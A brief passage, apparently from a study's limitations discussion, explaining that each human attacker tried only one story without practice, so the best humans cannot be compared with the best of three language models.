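Each person attacked a single story without practice, so every human attacker was a beginner. With only one attack per person, it is also impossible to identify the skilled attackers and compare the best of them with the best of three language models.
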